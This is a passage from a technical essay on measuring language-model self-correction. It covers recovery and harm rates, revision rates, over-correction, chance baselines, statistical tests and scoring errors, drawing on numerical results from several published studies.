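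A net gain also has to be large enough to justify the extra computation. One round of review in Huang and colleagues' procedure takes three model calls instead of one, and it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 75.1%. In a separate run with another version of GPT-3.5, they took the majority of three independent answers to each question, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%. A review that gained two or three points would have improved on a single answer but still been a worse use of three calls than majority voting.

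The argument for using the net gain weakens when some errors do more harm than others. A wrong answer to a given question does the same harm whether or not the model first answered correctly, so counting harmful flips more heavily requires a further reason. One is that the user may already have acted on the initial answer. Another is that the questions a model gets right at first are often easy ones, where people may be less inclined to check the answer. Zhang gives a formula that weights harmful flips more heavily than helpful ones, but the experiments use equal weights. If a harmful flip does k times as much harm as a helpful flip does good, the recovery rate needed to break even is k times as high as it is with equal weights.

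Whether review is worthwhile depends partly on the ratio of repairs to spoiled answers. In Zhang's BoolQ results, OLMo-3.1-32B repaired 96 answers and spoiled 40, for a net gain of 1.7 points. Review stops being worthwhile for that model once a spoiled answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a repair does good. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the threshold is about 8.7 times. You can't calculate either threshold from the net gain.

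A net gain measured on one set of questions may also not carry over to another. If the new questions are easier, initial accuracy and the multiplier both rise, so a gain can become a loss even if the two rates stay the same. A developer who knows the rates and the initial accuracy can calculate this effect, but the rates may change too. Reitich estimated them from two batches of arithmetic problems and used them to predict how accurate Mistral would be on a third batch after reading Llama 3.2's solutions. When the third batch had the same mix of simple and deeply nested problems, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When Reitich recalculated the results as if all the problems were at a single depth of nesting, the average error was 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each depth reduced the average error to 3.8 points, which is still larger than many reported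 net gains.

Another of Reitich's experiments suggests that a different mix of questions could turn a net gain into a loss. Llama 3.2 wrote two solutions to each GSM8K question, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose between them. Accuracy rose from 71.8% for the first solution to 74.0% for the chosen one. But on the 134 questions that were at least six sentences long, it fell from 53.7% to 51.5%. These questions had the lowest initial accuracy of any length group, so a gain should have been easier because a larger share of the answers were wrong and could be corrected. Accuracy fell because Qwen 2.5 rarely switched from a wrong answer to a right one on long questions, and switched from right to wrong more often than on shorter ones. This evidence is thin, because the fall amounts to three questions and Reitich settled on sentence count after trying six ways of grouping the problems.

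The net gain also compares only reviewing every answer with reviewing none, but a developer may be able to review only some. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the accounting identity to this case. Suppose the wrong answers chosen for review are as likely to be corrected as other wrong answers, and the right answers chosen are as likely to be made wrong as other right answers. Selective review then raises accuracy if the rate at which it picks wrong answers, divided by the rate at which it picks right ones, exceeds the ratio of harmful to helpful flips when the model reviews everything. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, that ratio is 159 ÷ 122, or 1.3. A rule that sent wrong answers for review at 1.5 times the rate of right ones would turn the model's loss into a gain, though a small one if the rule sent few answers.

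## How often a model revises and which revisions are over-corrections

A model can have a low harm rate because it distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones, or because it rarely changes any answer. The revision rate helps to separate these cases by measuring the share of all questions on which the final answer differs from the initial one, whether the change helps, harms or makes no difference to the score. In Zhang's GSM8K run, for example, OLMo-3-7B neither spoiled any correct answers nor corrected any wrong ones.

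### What counts as a revision

Researchers use "revision" for three different events: the model states that its answer was wrong, it rewrites its solution, or its final answer changes. Each can happen without the others. In the sheep problem from Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 apologised for a mistake and then gave the same answer again. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript in which GPT-3.5 defended its answer and then changed it. Asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, the model correctly chose "field" from five options. When the experimenters told it to find problems with its answer, it replied that snakes also live elsewhere, but that field should still be the correct answer. They then told it to improve its answer, and it chose "tropical forest", a change that a count of stated decisions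 would miss.

A prompt can also stop a model from saying that it has revised its answer. One of Stav and colleagues' prompts tells the model not to apologise or mention that it is correcting a mistake, so a count of stated revisions would miss most of the changed answers. The same prompt requires a newly written solution every time, even when the critique found no errors, so counting rewritten texts would give a revision rate of 100%. Counting rewrites is just as uninformative for the method in *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). A model drafts several solutions to a mathematics problem, puts each through repeated rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and takes a majority vote. The text changes in every round, whether or not the answer does.

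Only a change in the final answer can be compared with recovery and harm rates, since those are also based on final answers. But it doesn't show why the answer changed. The model may have found an error, or it may have solved the problem again and reached a different answer.

### Wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers

The four-cell table of right and wrong answers isn't enough to calculate a revision rate. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed its GSM8K answers in Zhang's study, 425 answers flipped between right and wrong, and 708 were wrong both times. Its revision rate could be anywhere from 32%, if it kept all 708 wrong answers, to 86%, if it replaced all of them with different wrong answers.

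In 2024, Liu and colleagues closed this gap by splitting the "wrong still wrong" cell in two, and used the resulting five labels to compare three review prompts. With the first, taken from Huang and colleagues, they asked the model to find problems with the answer. With the second, they asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where the logic went wrong. With the third, which they considered neutral, they asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer. The table gives their counts for GPT-3.5 on 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions.

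| Label | Before and after review | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2C | Correct, still correct | 778 | 870 | 916 |
| C2I | Correct to incorrect | 149 | 57 | 11 |
| I2C | Incorrect to correct | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| I2I-C | Incorrect to a different incorrect answer | 43 | 39 | 17 |
| I2I-NC | Incorrect, unchanged | 219 | 239 | 265 |

The revision rate is the sum of the three middle rows divided by 1,221. It falls from 18.3% with the "find problems" prompt to 9.2% and then 3.3% with the neutral one. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are now of historical interest, but few later studies give such a complete count.

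Changes from one wrong answer to another can outnumber all other changes combined. With the "find problems" prompt, a small Mistral model changed 322 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers. It corrected 51 wrong answers, made 47 correct answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another 224 times. Accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.1%, and even the four-cell table would show only the 98 changes that affected whether an answer was correct.

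### The two steps of a repair

To repair a wrong answer, a model has to change it and then land on the right one. The recovery rate is the product of these two chances:

recovery rate = share of wrong answers changed × share of those changes that land on the correct answer

The second factor can be called the hit rate. Mistral changed 275 of its 702 wrong GSM8K answers (39.2%), and 51 of those changes produced the correct answer, for a hit rate of 18.5% and a recovery rate of 7.3%. It changed wrong answers fairly often, but usually to other wrong answers. GPT-4 had the opposite problem on 200 CommonSenseQA questions with the neutral prompt, changing only 9 of its 38 wrong answers but correcting 7 of those 9. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Mistral needed to get better at solving the problems and GPT-4 at detecting its errors.

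If a question has only one correct answer, any change to that answer makes it wrong, so the harm rate equals the share of correct answers that the model changes. In error detection, this share is called the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the model treats a correct answer as faulty. The two rates can differ when a question has several acceptable answers. For example, a model can rewrite a working computer program into another working program, which is a false alarm but does no harm.

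The precision of revision is the share of changed answers that are helpful flips. The table shows all these measures for GPT-3.5, calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts.

| | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | 18.3% | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Wrong answers changed | 25.5% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Hit rate | 42.7% | 29.1% | 41.4% |
| Recovery rate | 10.9% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
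| Harm rate (false-alarm rate) | 16.1% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Precision of revision | 14.3% | 14.3% | 30.0% |

The "find problems" prompt gave the highest recovery rate of the three prompts, but it also made GPT-3.5 change correct answers 13 times as often as the neutral prompt did. Only one in seven of the changes GPT-3.5 made with this prompt corrected a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a leading prompt lowers accuracy because it makes a model change a random selection of the answers it would otherwise have kept. Their counts roughly fit this explanation. With the neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 kept 916 correct answers and 265 wrong ones. The "find problems" prompt produced 184 more changes. If these had fallen at random on the kept answers, about 143 would have hit correct answers and 41 wrong ones, close to the actual increases of 138 and 46. The prompt therefore made the model change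 more answers without making it much better at choosing which ones to change. The replacements were less random. Of the 46 extra changes to wrong answers, 20 (43%) produced the correct answer, compared with the 25% expected from picking blindly among the other four options.

### How the number of possible answers affects the rates

A model that changes answers at random still repairs some of them, and how many depends on the number of options. Suppose it changes a share r of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, and picks the new answer at random from the remaining options. Its harm rate is r. On yes-or-no questions its recovery rate is also r, because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. With k options, a changed answer has one chance in k − 1 of being right, so the recovery rate is r ÷ (k − 1). The net change in accuracy is then:

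A1 − A0 = r × (1 − k × A0) ÷ (k − 1)

On yes-or-no questions, this simplifies to r × (1 − 2A0). The table shows the results for a model that starts at 80% accuracy and changes 10% of its answers at random.

| Possible answers | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Net change | Precision of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | −6.0 points | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.3% | −7.3 points | 6.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | −7.5 points | 5% |
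| Any number | 10% | Almost 0% | −8.0 points | Almost 0% |

Random changes lower accuracy whenever the model starts above 1/k, the score it would get by guessing among k options. Liu and colleagues proved this in 2024, and Bilal and colleagues use the same formula to argue in favour of self-correction. They treat a model's first answer as a randomly disturbed version of what it has learned, and argue that a review can remove some of the disturbance. The formula shows that such disturbances would lower accuracy, but only an experiment can determine whether a review removes them or adds new ones.

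How good a recovery rate is therefore depends on the number of answer options. On yes-or-no questions, a model would recover 10% of its errors by changing a tenth of its answers at random. With four options, it would have to change 30% of its answers at random to reach the same rate, and it would spoil 30% of its correct answers. The recovery rate should therefore be compared with the harm rate divided by k − 1, where k is the number of options, because random changes would produce that recovery rate. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 had a harm rate of 16.1% on five-option questions, so random changes would have repaired 4.0% of its errors. It repaired 10.9%, which is better than chance, but it still lost 9.6 points of accuracy because it spoiled more answers than it repaired.

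Real models don't choose at random, so the number of options may matter less than the formula implies. With the "find problems" prompt, Mistral's hit rate was 48.2% on five-option CommonSenseQA questions and 18.5% on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. The gap was much smaller for GPT-3.5, which had hit rates of 42.7% and 38.6%. The two tests also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the difference.

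Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked models the same questions with and without answer options. One set of questions asked whom a pronoun referred to, and the other invited popular misconceptions. Six models, ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed their answers up to five times. On average, models flipped less often on the multiple-choice versions, keeping their correct answers but seldom fixing wrong ones. Free answers flipped often, at first mostly from wrong to right and later increasingly from right to wrong.

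Fewer repairs in multiple choice are consistent with the arithmetic, which compares models that change the same share of their answers. Rahmani and colleagues explain the difference by saying that models presented with options rarely change their answers, which they call "logit inertia" (logits are the scores from which a model picks its next word). Their flip counts can't confirm this, because they record only changes between right and wrong. In both of the multiple-choice transcripts they print, Llama-3.1-8B responded to its first review by replacing one wrong option with another. Some of the apparent inertia is therefore a failure to find the right option when the model does change its answer. One question asked which church all Mexicans belong to. The model moved from its first wrong choice to "95% of Mexicans are Catholics", and reached the correct option, that there is no such church,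 only at the fifth review.

One exception to the average is Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on the multiple-choice misconception questions rose from 53.7% to 67.4% after one review when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It must have corrected at least about 30% of its wrong answers to gain that much.

### When most changes end in a wrong answer

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) focused on changed answers. They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and a one-billion-parameter Llama from Meta. The questions came from GSM8K, from the harder part of the MATH-500 competition mathematics set, from the AIME mathematics competition, and from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Either a single model reviewed its own answer, following Huang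 and colleagues' procedure, or three copies of a model debated over five rounds. They ran each combination three times and counted any changed answer as the model having "detected" a problem.

In the debates, models changed between 1.3% and 21% of their answers from one round to the next. In the self-correction runs, Gemini changed 1.2% of its answers on the hard mathematics problems and 5.2% on GPQA, while GPT-4.1 changed 10.2% and 21.7%. The two models started with similar accuracy on both tests, so initial errors alone don't explain why GPT-4.1 changed more answers. In all 14 combinations the researchers analysed, most changes (53% to 94%) ended in a wrong answer. For self-correction alone, the range was 65% to 89%.

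Accuracy rises whenever a model corrects more answers than it spoils, even if most of its changes end wrong, because changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. So they can't conclude from this that further rounds of review can't be expected to raise accuracy unless the share of changes ending wrong comes down. With Liu and colleagues' neutral prompt, Mistral changed 144 of its GSM8K answers, and 118 of them (82%) ended up wrong, but 107 of those had already been wrong. It corrected 26 answers and spoiled 11, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points. A model has to get more than half of its changes right to raise its accuracy only on yes-or-no questions, where there is no second wrong answer to move to.

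The important question is how many of the wrong final answers started out right. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were to initially correct answers, and they group those that ended wrong with changes from one wrong answer to another. In the 2024 study, by contrast, two-thirds of the changes GPT-3.5 made in response to the "find problems" prompt were to initially correct answers. Nilayam and colleagues' own results suggest that the 2% figure doesn't describe their self-correction runs. That would be a simpler explanation for the low figure than newer models being more careful or harder tests leaving fewer correct answers to spoil.

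In every run analysed, at least 11% of the changes ended in a correct answer, but accuracy still fell by 2 points for GPT-4.1 on GPQA and by 10 points for the small Llama model on GSM8K. Accuracy would have risen in every run if fewer than 2% of the changes had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The GPQA result is detailed enough to estimate the missing number. Over three runs of 198 questions, GPT-4.1 changed 126 answers, of which 43 ended right and 83 wrong. The number of correct answers fell by 12, so spoiled answers must have outnumbered the 43 repairs by about 12. That makes roughly 55 spoiled answers, or 44% of all changes, and a harm rate of about 14%. The estimate is slightly uncertain because the researchers left out about 12 pairs of answers that their program couldn't read. Even if those pairs explain the whole fall in accuracy, GPT-4.1 spoiled at least 43 correct answers,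 a third of its changes. An average over all the study's runs could be lower, since almost nine-tenths of the changes came from debates. For self-correction, though, the study's results seem consistent with the others in showing that models spoil a considerable number of correct answers.

### Telling over-correction apart from other revisions

Over-correction means revising a correct answer into a wrong one. A clear example is GPT-3.5 changing its answer from "field" to "tropical forest". Two other kinds of revision can also look excessive, but they don't fit this definition.

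In an unnecessary revision, a model reopens a correct answer and ends with a correct answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' transcripts, a model was asked where you find the most leaves and correctly chose the forest. Told to find problems with its answer, it discussed whether a large compost pile might hold more leaves and whether "ground" could include the forest floor, then chose the forest again. Told to improve its answer, it repeated much of this discussion and still chose the forest. Together, the two extra replies were more than three times as long as the original answer. They added time and expense, but the harm rate rightly excludes them.

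Frequent revision can still be useful. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) includes a problem about a custodian who has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each. The question is what percentage of the working time is spent cleaning. A small Qwen model calculated 250%, declared a mistake, and got 250% again. It twice labeled a correct multiplication as the error before it compared the 20 hours of cleaning with the 40 hours of work and reached the correct answer, 50%. Most of these attempts didn't improve the answer, but a rule that stopped the model after one or two would have left it with an impossible result.

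A high revision rate is not evidence of over-correction. With the neutral prompt, Mistral revised 10.9% of its GSM8K answers, more than three times GPT-3.5's rate on CommonSenseQA. But its harm rate was only 1.8%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5, and its accuracy improved more.

A high revision rate is not evidence of skill either. The Qwen model had learned to revise through SFS-DPO-R, the training method that the 2026 study proposes. This method first trains a model to prefer correct reasoning steps, then to prefer flagging and repairing a wrong step over continuing from it. A simpler version, SFS-DPO, leaves out the error explanations, which GPT-4o wrote. The study compares both versions with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R (by Ma and colleagues), on Llama-3.1-8B.

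| Training method | "Self-correction rate" | Wrong steps flagged | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 45.3% | 49.9% | 83.3% | 48.5% |
| S²R | 46.5% | 54.6% | 84.4% | 48.7% |
| SFS-DPO | 28.8% | 33.2% | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| SFS-DPO-R | 23.9% | 35.9% | 87.1% | 51.7% |

The methods with the highest self-correction rates gave the lowest accuracy. After training with SFS-DPO-R, the self-correction rate rose in five of seven models and fell in two, while accuracy on both tests improved in all seven.

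*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* defines the rate as the share of solutions that are correct among those in which the model decided to correct itself, but then discusses it as the frequency of correction, so it's unclear what the rate measures. The researchers identified these decisions from phrases such as "Wait, this doesn't seem right", so the rate is based on stated revisions rather than changed answers. They suggest that the earlier methods teach models to correct themselves too much, which may be true, but the table has no harm rates to support it. The new methods could also have outperformed the earlier ones because their first stage of training made the models better at getting the steps right the first time.

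The study's example of excessive correction shows why such cases are hard to count. In a football drill, each of 11 players must pass to each of the other ten three times, for a total of 330 passes. The LEMMA-trained model first calculated 165, checked its work and got 330, then decided that this was inconsistent with its earlier result and went back to 165. An experimenter who compared only the first and last answers would record an unchanged wrong answer, and would need to log the middle answer to detect the over-correction.

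## Telling correction apart from chance and scoring error

A helpful flip doesn't show that the review produced the right answer. Because a model's word choices are usually partly random, answering every question twice without any review would turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. A scoring program can also record a flip when the answer hasn't really changed, or miss one when it has.

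### What a fresh second answer would do

Suppose a model ignores its initial answer and solves each question again from scratch. If it has a probability p_i of answering question i correctly each time, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p_i × (1 − p_i). The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p_i) × p_i, which is the same. Helpful and harmful flips are therefore equally common on average, so the expected net gain is zero.

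The recovery and harm rates can still look impressive. For example, a model might always answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly (p = 1) and have an even chance on each of the other 500 (p = 0.5).

| | Always right | Right half the time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Initially correct | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Initially wrong | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Helpful flips | 0 | 125 | 125 |
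| Harmful flips | 0 | 125 | 125 |

Initial accuracy is 75%. The recovery rate is 125 ÷ 250, or 50%, and the harm rate is 125 ÷ 750, or 16.7%. The model produced its second answers without using its first answers, so these rates don't show that it can find and fix half of its mistakes.

The recovery and harm rates expected by chance depend on more than initial accuracy. Suppose a model initially gets 75% of questions right. If it had a 75% chance of being right on every question, fresh second answers would give a recovery rate of 75% and a harm rate of 25%. If it always got the same three-quarters of the questions right and the rest wrong, both rates would be zero. The experimenter therefore has to measure the baseline by having the model answer the same questions again without seeing its first answers.

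The fresh answers need the same settings as the review. If the second attempt has a higher token limit or a lower temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are), its probability of success may change from p_i to q_i. The expected net gain is then the average of q_i minus the average of p_i, even if the model ignores its first answer. At a temperature of zero, a model given the same prompt twice almost always gives the same answer, so the baseline would show hardly any flips, but a review prompt could still change answers merely because it is worded differently. In that case, rewording the original question for the fresh answers would give a fairer baseline.

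Comparing the review with a single fresh answer tests whether seeing the first answer helps. Because a review uses more computation than one answer, testing whether it is a good use of computation requires comparing it with a majority vote over as many fresh answers as the same amount of computation can produce.

### What happened when researchers compared them

*Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a study by researchers at Amazon, had five models answer 709 four-option mathematics questions, then either revise their answers or generate new ones. Over ten repeated runs, revising was not significantly better than generating a new answer for any model, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly but significantly worse. This comparison tests net accuracy, so it doesn't show that revising and regenerating produced the same flips.

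The study's human participants also revised their answers without outside information, and their average accuracy on the same questions rose from 83% to 88%. Thinking for longer can evidently help without new facts, which contradicts the researchers' explanation that a review without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer. The models' failure seems to lie instead in how they reviewed their answers.

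In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal and colleagues compared a majority vote over eight solutions that a model had refined for four rounds with a vote over eight unrefined solutions. Across five mathematics benchmarks, refinement raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 39.0% to 44.6%, and that of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 13.2% to 25.7%. But the refined vote took 104 model calls and the unrefined vote took 8, because each refined solution needed 13 calls, one for the draft and three for each round. Bilal and colleagues state that they matched the number of solutions rather than the computation.

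They also measured how often individual answers changed, how often they went from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong, and the difference between those last two rates, called the net correction benefit. All are joint rates. For some models and rounds, the net correction benefit was negative even though the vote improved, which they attribute to the vote outweighing isolated harmful flips. Their measures compare the answers just before and just after the correction step, so they exclude any flip that happens at the start of a round, when the model continues or rewrites its previous solution.

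Two months later, several of the same researchers compared revision with voting over fresh answers, giving both the same amount of compute. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model revise each solution until a revision reproduced it word for word, then start a new solution, and so on until the compute ran out. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the largest compute budget, revision did about as well as voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks. Voting scored about 2 points higher on OlympiadBench and 7.3 points higher on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. On MATH500, the budget allowed about 97 fresh solutions per question, but only 16 when the model also revised them. The revision procedure differs from the earlier one, so this isn't a direct retest, but it suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from using more compute.

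The revisions on MATH500 changed 663 answers from wrong to correct and 357 from correct to wrong. Some of that net gain may be due to temperature, because the model wrote its first drafts at 0.7 and its revisions at zero. Fresh answers at zero might also have been more accurate than the drafts.

One problem from the study shows how revision can succeed where voting fails. The model had to name the curve described by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. Of 61 fresh solutions, 34 gave "circle", so the vote was wrong. One solution that went through revision had correctly derived an ellipse but returned to "circle" in its last lines. The model kept the first 602 tokens and rewrote only the ending, so this was clearly a correction rather than a fresh attempt. With revision, the vote was 13 to 5 for the right answer. This is a single, chosen example, but the comparison across models and benchmarks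 also suggests that revision helps only where it corrects more answers than it spoils. Where harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones, voting over fresh answers scored an average of 8.7 points higher than revision.

### Repairs without detection

Li found another sign that models can repair a wrong solution by solving the problem again. Li asked three models to check and correct their wrong solutions, and separately asked them whether each solution was correct.

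| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Repaired | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired at least 28 solutions that it had not recognised as wrong. Li suggests that some models fix errors by accident when they solve the problem again. When given a hint, which was the model's own guess at which step contained the error, Haiku and GPT-3.5 each made over 40% fewer repairs. This also supports Li's suggestion, though bad guesses could have misled the models. DeepSeek-Chat repaired more errors with hints, although Li writes that they hurt all three models.

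Haiku may also have detected more errors while correcting than the detection test suggests. The detection prompt asked for a verdict before an explanation, which left little room for checking the work, while the correction prompt instructed the model to check each step. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is also hard to interpret, because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Generating new answers to the same questions would show how many of the repairs needed a review. Li ran the models at a temperature of zero, so the questions would need rewording to produce different answers.

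### Testing the net change

Even when a review has no effect on accuracy on average, the numbers of helpful and harmful flips will usually differ by chance. The standard check is McNemar's test, published in 1947, which excludes questions on which both answers were right or both were wrong. If helpful and harmful flips are equally likely, the remaining questions should split like tosses of a fair coin. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

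Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 27 helpful and 31 harmful flips in Zhang's GSM8K run. If helpful and harmful flips were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time (p = 0.69), so there is no evidence that the review changed the model's accuracy. For p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, at least 37 of the 58 flips would have had to go the same way. The 95% interval for the net change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 1.4 percentage points to a gain of about 0.8.

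The test covers only the net change, not the size of the recovery or harm rate. Phi spoiled 31 of 1,220 correct answers. If it had spoiled 31 of only 40, the p-value would be the same. Likewise, the p-value of about 0.03 for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ is reasonable evidence that the review lowered accuracy, but readers can't tell from it that the model also repaired 35% of its errors.

The test also doesn't distinguish correction from chance. Flips would split evenly if the model simply answered each question afresh, but also if the review led it to fix some errors and introduce an equal number. Phi ran at a temperature of 0.6, so two fresh answers to the same question would sometimes have differed. Only a set of such answers could show how many of its 58 flips were due to the review. If the second attempt had better settings, they could also explain a significant gain.

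### How precise the two rates are

The recovery and harm rates each need their own interval. For Phi, Wilson's method, a common way to calculate intervals for percentages, gives these results:

- recovery rate: 27 ÷ 99 = 27.3%, with a 95% interval of 19.5% to 36.8%
- harm rate: 31 ÷ 1,220 = 2.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 3.6%

The recovery rate is much less certain because Phi made only 99 errors. This uncertainty grows as models improve. A model with 99% accuracy on GSM8K gets about 13 questions wrong, so a single repair moves its recovery rate by almost 8 points. If it repairs four of the 13, the interval runs from 13% to 58%. Estimating a recovery rate of around 30% to within 5 points requires about 320 wrong answers. A model with 75% accuracy makes that many errors in roughly 1,300 questions, about the size of the GSM8K test, but a model with 99% accuracy would need some 32,000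 questions. Harder questions produce errors faster, but the recovery rate then applies to those questions rather than the original set.

Repeating the same questions adds less information than it seems to. Of the 126 answers that GPT-4.1 changed over three runs of the GPQA questions, Nilayam and colleagues found that 65.9% ended up wrong. They calculated an interval of 57% to 74% as if the 126 changes were independent. But the model may have changed its answer to the same question in all three runs, so they warn that their intervals may be too narrow. If all three runs were identical, there would be only 42 independent changes, and the interval would widen to about 51% to 78%. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their runs, when calculating the interval.

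Comparisons between groups of models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues compared two small Qwen3.5 models with two larger ones on three tasks. The odds of a harmful flip were 21 times as high for the small models, and an analysis of 3,815 answers gave a p-value below one in a billion. But the answers came from only four models. Four models can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a test that treats each model as one observation can't give a p-value below one in three. Chen and colleagues report both figures and claim a difference only between the models they tested.

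### Flips that scoring creates or hides

All these statistics assume that the scoring program recorded the answers correctly, and the number of flips can depend heavily on its rules. In Zhang's records, OLMo-3-7B had no flips on GSM8K even though 786 of its initial answers were wrong. However, the experimenter's rule had kept the old answer on 1,301 of the 1,319 questions, often by default, and the prompt had told the model to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete error. The run therefore can't show whether the model would have corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones under a different rule.

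For three other models, Zhang compared the accuracy under the KEEP/CHANGE rule with the accuracy from reading the new answer directly.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Revised accuracy under the rule | Revised accuracy read directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |

Depending on the scoring rule, OLMo-3.1-32B shows either a small gain or a loss of more than 20 points, and Qwen2.5-32B seems to lose either almost nothing or everything. Zhang classed 664 of Qwen2.5-32B's responses as failed changes, so the 0% probably reflects their format rather than the model's arithmetic.

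Unreadable answers can also distort flip counts, because most studies mark them wrong. An answer that becomes readable on review can count as a helpful flip even if the answer itself didn't change, and one that becomes unreadable can count as a harmful flip. In Phi's run, the totals imply that three answers became unreadable on review and one became readable. Up to three of the 31 harmful flips could therefore be formatting failures, which would account for most of the four-answer deficit.

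Chen and colleagues found much larger effects. They separated accuracy changes on questions where both the initial and revised answers were readable from changes caused by answers becoming readable or unreadable. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, but only 0.8 points came from questions where both answers were readable. About a fifth of its initial answers had been unreadable.

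The 0.8-point figure may be too low, because it leaves out any real repairs among those unreadable answers. As a check, Chen and colleagues took the model's existing text from before and after review and forced the model to finish each with an option letter. The gain then shrank to 5.3 points. They can't tell whether the remaining difference comes from real repairs or from asking the model for its answer once more.

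Changing the prompts and token limits can reverse the measured effect of review. With the original prompts, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B often ran out of tokens before answering, and review lowered its MMLU accuracy by 5.3 points. With repaired prompts and higher limits, review raised its accuracy by 8.0 points. In both cases, accuracy changed little on questions where both the initial and reviewed answers were readable.

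A scoring program can also extract an answer from a response that doesn't contain one. In some early runs, Chen and colleagues' program fell back on any standalone letter in an unfinished multiple-choice response, even if it was just the word "A". When they had the model finish its responses in two of these runs, its answers matched the extracted letters only 28% and 43% of the time. Errors like these produce flips in both directions and can look very much like chance. Reporting unreadable answers as a separate category helps. Each answer is then right, wrong or unreadable, and the table has nine cells instead of four.

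Scoring programs can also record false flips when they treat equivalent answers as different. Nilayam and colleagues used a program that failed to match 12π with 37.7. Such a program records a harmful flip if the reference answer is 12π and the model rounds it to 37.7 on review. Nilayam and colleagues had a person check 30 cases, most of them chosen to be difficult, and three of the disagreements with the program came from equivalent answers in different forms. A more lenient comparison raised accuracy on the hard MATH-500 questions by 2.7 to 6.7 points.

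Sometimes these marking errors cancel out in the net gain but still distort the recovery rate. Chen and colleagues used algebra software to regrade 326 pairs of mathematics answers from Qwen3.5-4B, and 92 answers originally marked wrong were now marked right. The net gain stayed the same because the original grading program had been equally strict before and after review. But the recovery rate had looked lower than it was, because those 92 answers had been counted as errors when there was nothing to correct.

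### Which answer counts as the first

Reasoning models make corrections harder to count because they often propose an answer and revise it before they finish their first response. Suppose a model's first proposal is right on 700 of 1,000 questions. While still reasoning, it corrects 210 of the 300 wrong proposals and changes 10 right ones to wrong ones, so it finishes with 900 correct answers. When the experimenter then asks for a review, it corrects 15 of the remaining 100 errors and changes 18 correct answers to wrong ones. The recovery rate is 70% if measured from the first proposal to the end of the reasoning, but 15% if measured from the finished answer to the reviewed one.

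Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. Ma and colleagues compare the first and last attempts within a single response. Zhang asks for a review after the model has finished reasoning, which tests whether a further review helps a model that has already had the chance to check its work. The first attempt within a response is harder to identify than the answer given after reasoning, because a number in the middle of a calculation may be a proposed answer or an intermediate step.

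A token limit can make a model's initial answer arbitrary. Phi reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens in 650 initial responses and 546 revised ones. Each time, Zhang added "Final Answer:" and allowed eight more tokens for the answer. When the initial reasoning was cut off this way, a helpful flip may only mean that the model got further the second time.

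## Flip rates measured in recent models and under different prompts

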